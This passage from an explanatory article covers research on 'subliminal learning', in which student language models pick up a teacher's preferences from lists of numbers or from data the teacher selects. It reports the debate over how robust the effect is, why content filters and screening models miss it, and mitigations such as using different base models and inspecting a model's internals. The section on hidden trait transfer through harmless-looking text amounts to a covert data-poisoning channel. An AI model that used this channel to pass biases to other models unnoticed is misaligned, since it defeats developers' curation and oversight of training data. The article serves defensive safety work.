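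This suggests how a student model can pick up a preference for cats from a list of numbers. The shift in the teacher's activity slightly changes the probability of everything it writes, including digits. The student can reproduce those small changes by shifting its own activity in the same direction, which also changes what it says about animals. In a different model, a preference for cats affects the digits differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't push that model towards cats.

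The explanation also predicts which traits will spread. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, pushing the model's activity in the direction of the teacher's shift didn't change its favourite animal, and the students didn't acquire those preferences.

### How robust the effect is

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect fragile. With one size of LoRA, a common type of adapter, a student model whose teacher favored wolves chose wolves 50% of the time when given the same system prompt as in training. Without a system prompt, it chose them 13% of the time, close to the untrained model's 9%. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters instead of just an adapter, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1.

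A reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, attributes the earlier result to the training settings. With a suitable update size and enough data, students acquired the trait with every size of adapter, and also when all their parameters were trained. Training all the parameters took hundreds of thousands of examples, up to a million. Variety mattered more than repetition, since training on 25,800 different examples twice worked better than training on 10,000 examples 40 times.

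A small experiment that finds no transfer is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning on millions of examples, as with Olmo 3, is safe.

### What a content filter misses

A content filter finds nothing harmful in any single list of numbers, because the trait is carried by slight differences spread over thousands of lists. Nief and colleagues cite research that traced the transfer to the few positions where the teacher would produce a different number from a model without the trait. Excluding those positions from training stopped the transfer, but finding them requires a comparison between the predictions of models with and without the trait, which a developer who doesn't suspect the trait wouldn't know to make.

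Better filters may not stop a model from picking up traits from its training text. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments in which a teacher model's liking for something passed to a student model through the teacher's answers, even though other models that knew what to look for had screened them.

*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* also reports an experiment that used the teacher model to select training data rather than write it. The researchers started with ordinary pairs of better and worse answers, and kept the 5% for which an instruction to love owls most strengthened the model's preference for the better answer. A student model trained on those pairs mentioned owls more often in its stories. A biased model could therefore pass on its bias by selecting harmless text, which is a concern for curation because developers often use models to choose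 training data.

Developers who train on another model's output need to know which model wrote or selected it, and what traits that model had. Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's should reduce the risk that the student inherits unwanted traits. DeepSeek-R1 lacked that protection because some of its training examples came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had the same base model, though this doesn't show that R1 inherited anything unwanted. The same caution applies to training documents about good conduct if a model closely related to the student writes them.

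Content filters remain useful for keeping facts out of a model, because the models in these experiments passed on preferences and tendencies, not technical knowledge. Developers also have to test the trained model to check its conduct. Cloud and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's internal workings as well, since a test can only reveal traits that someone thought to look for.
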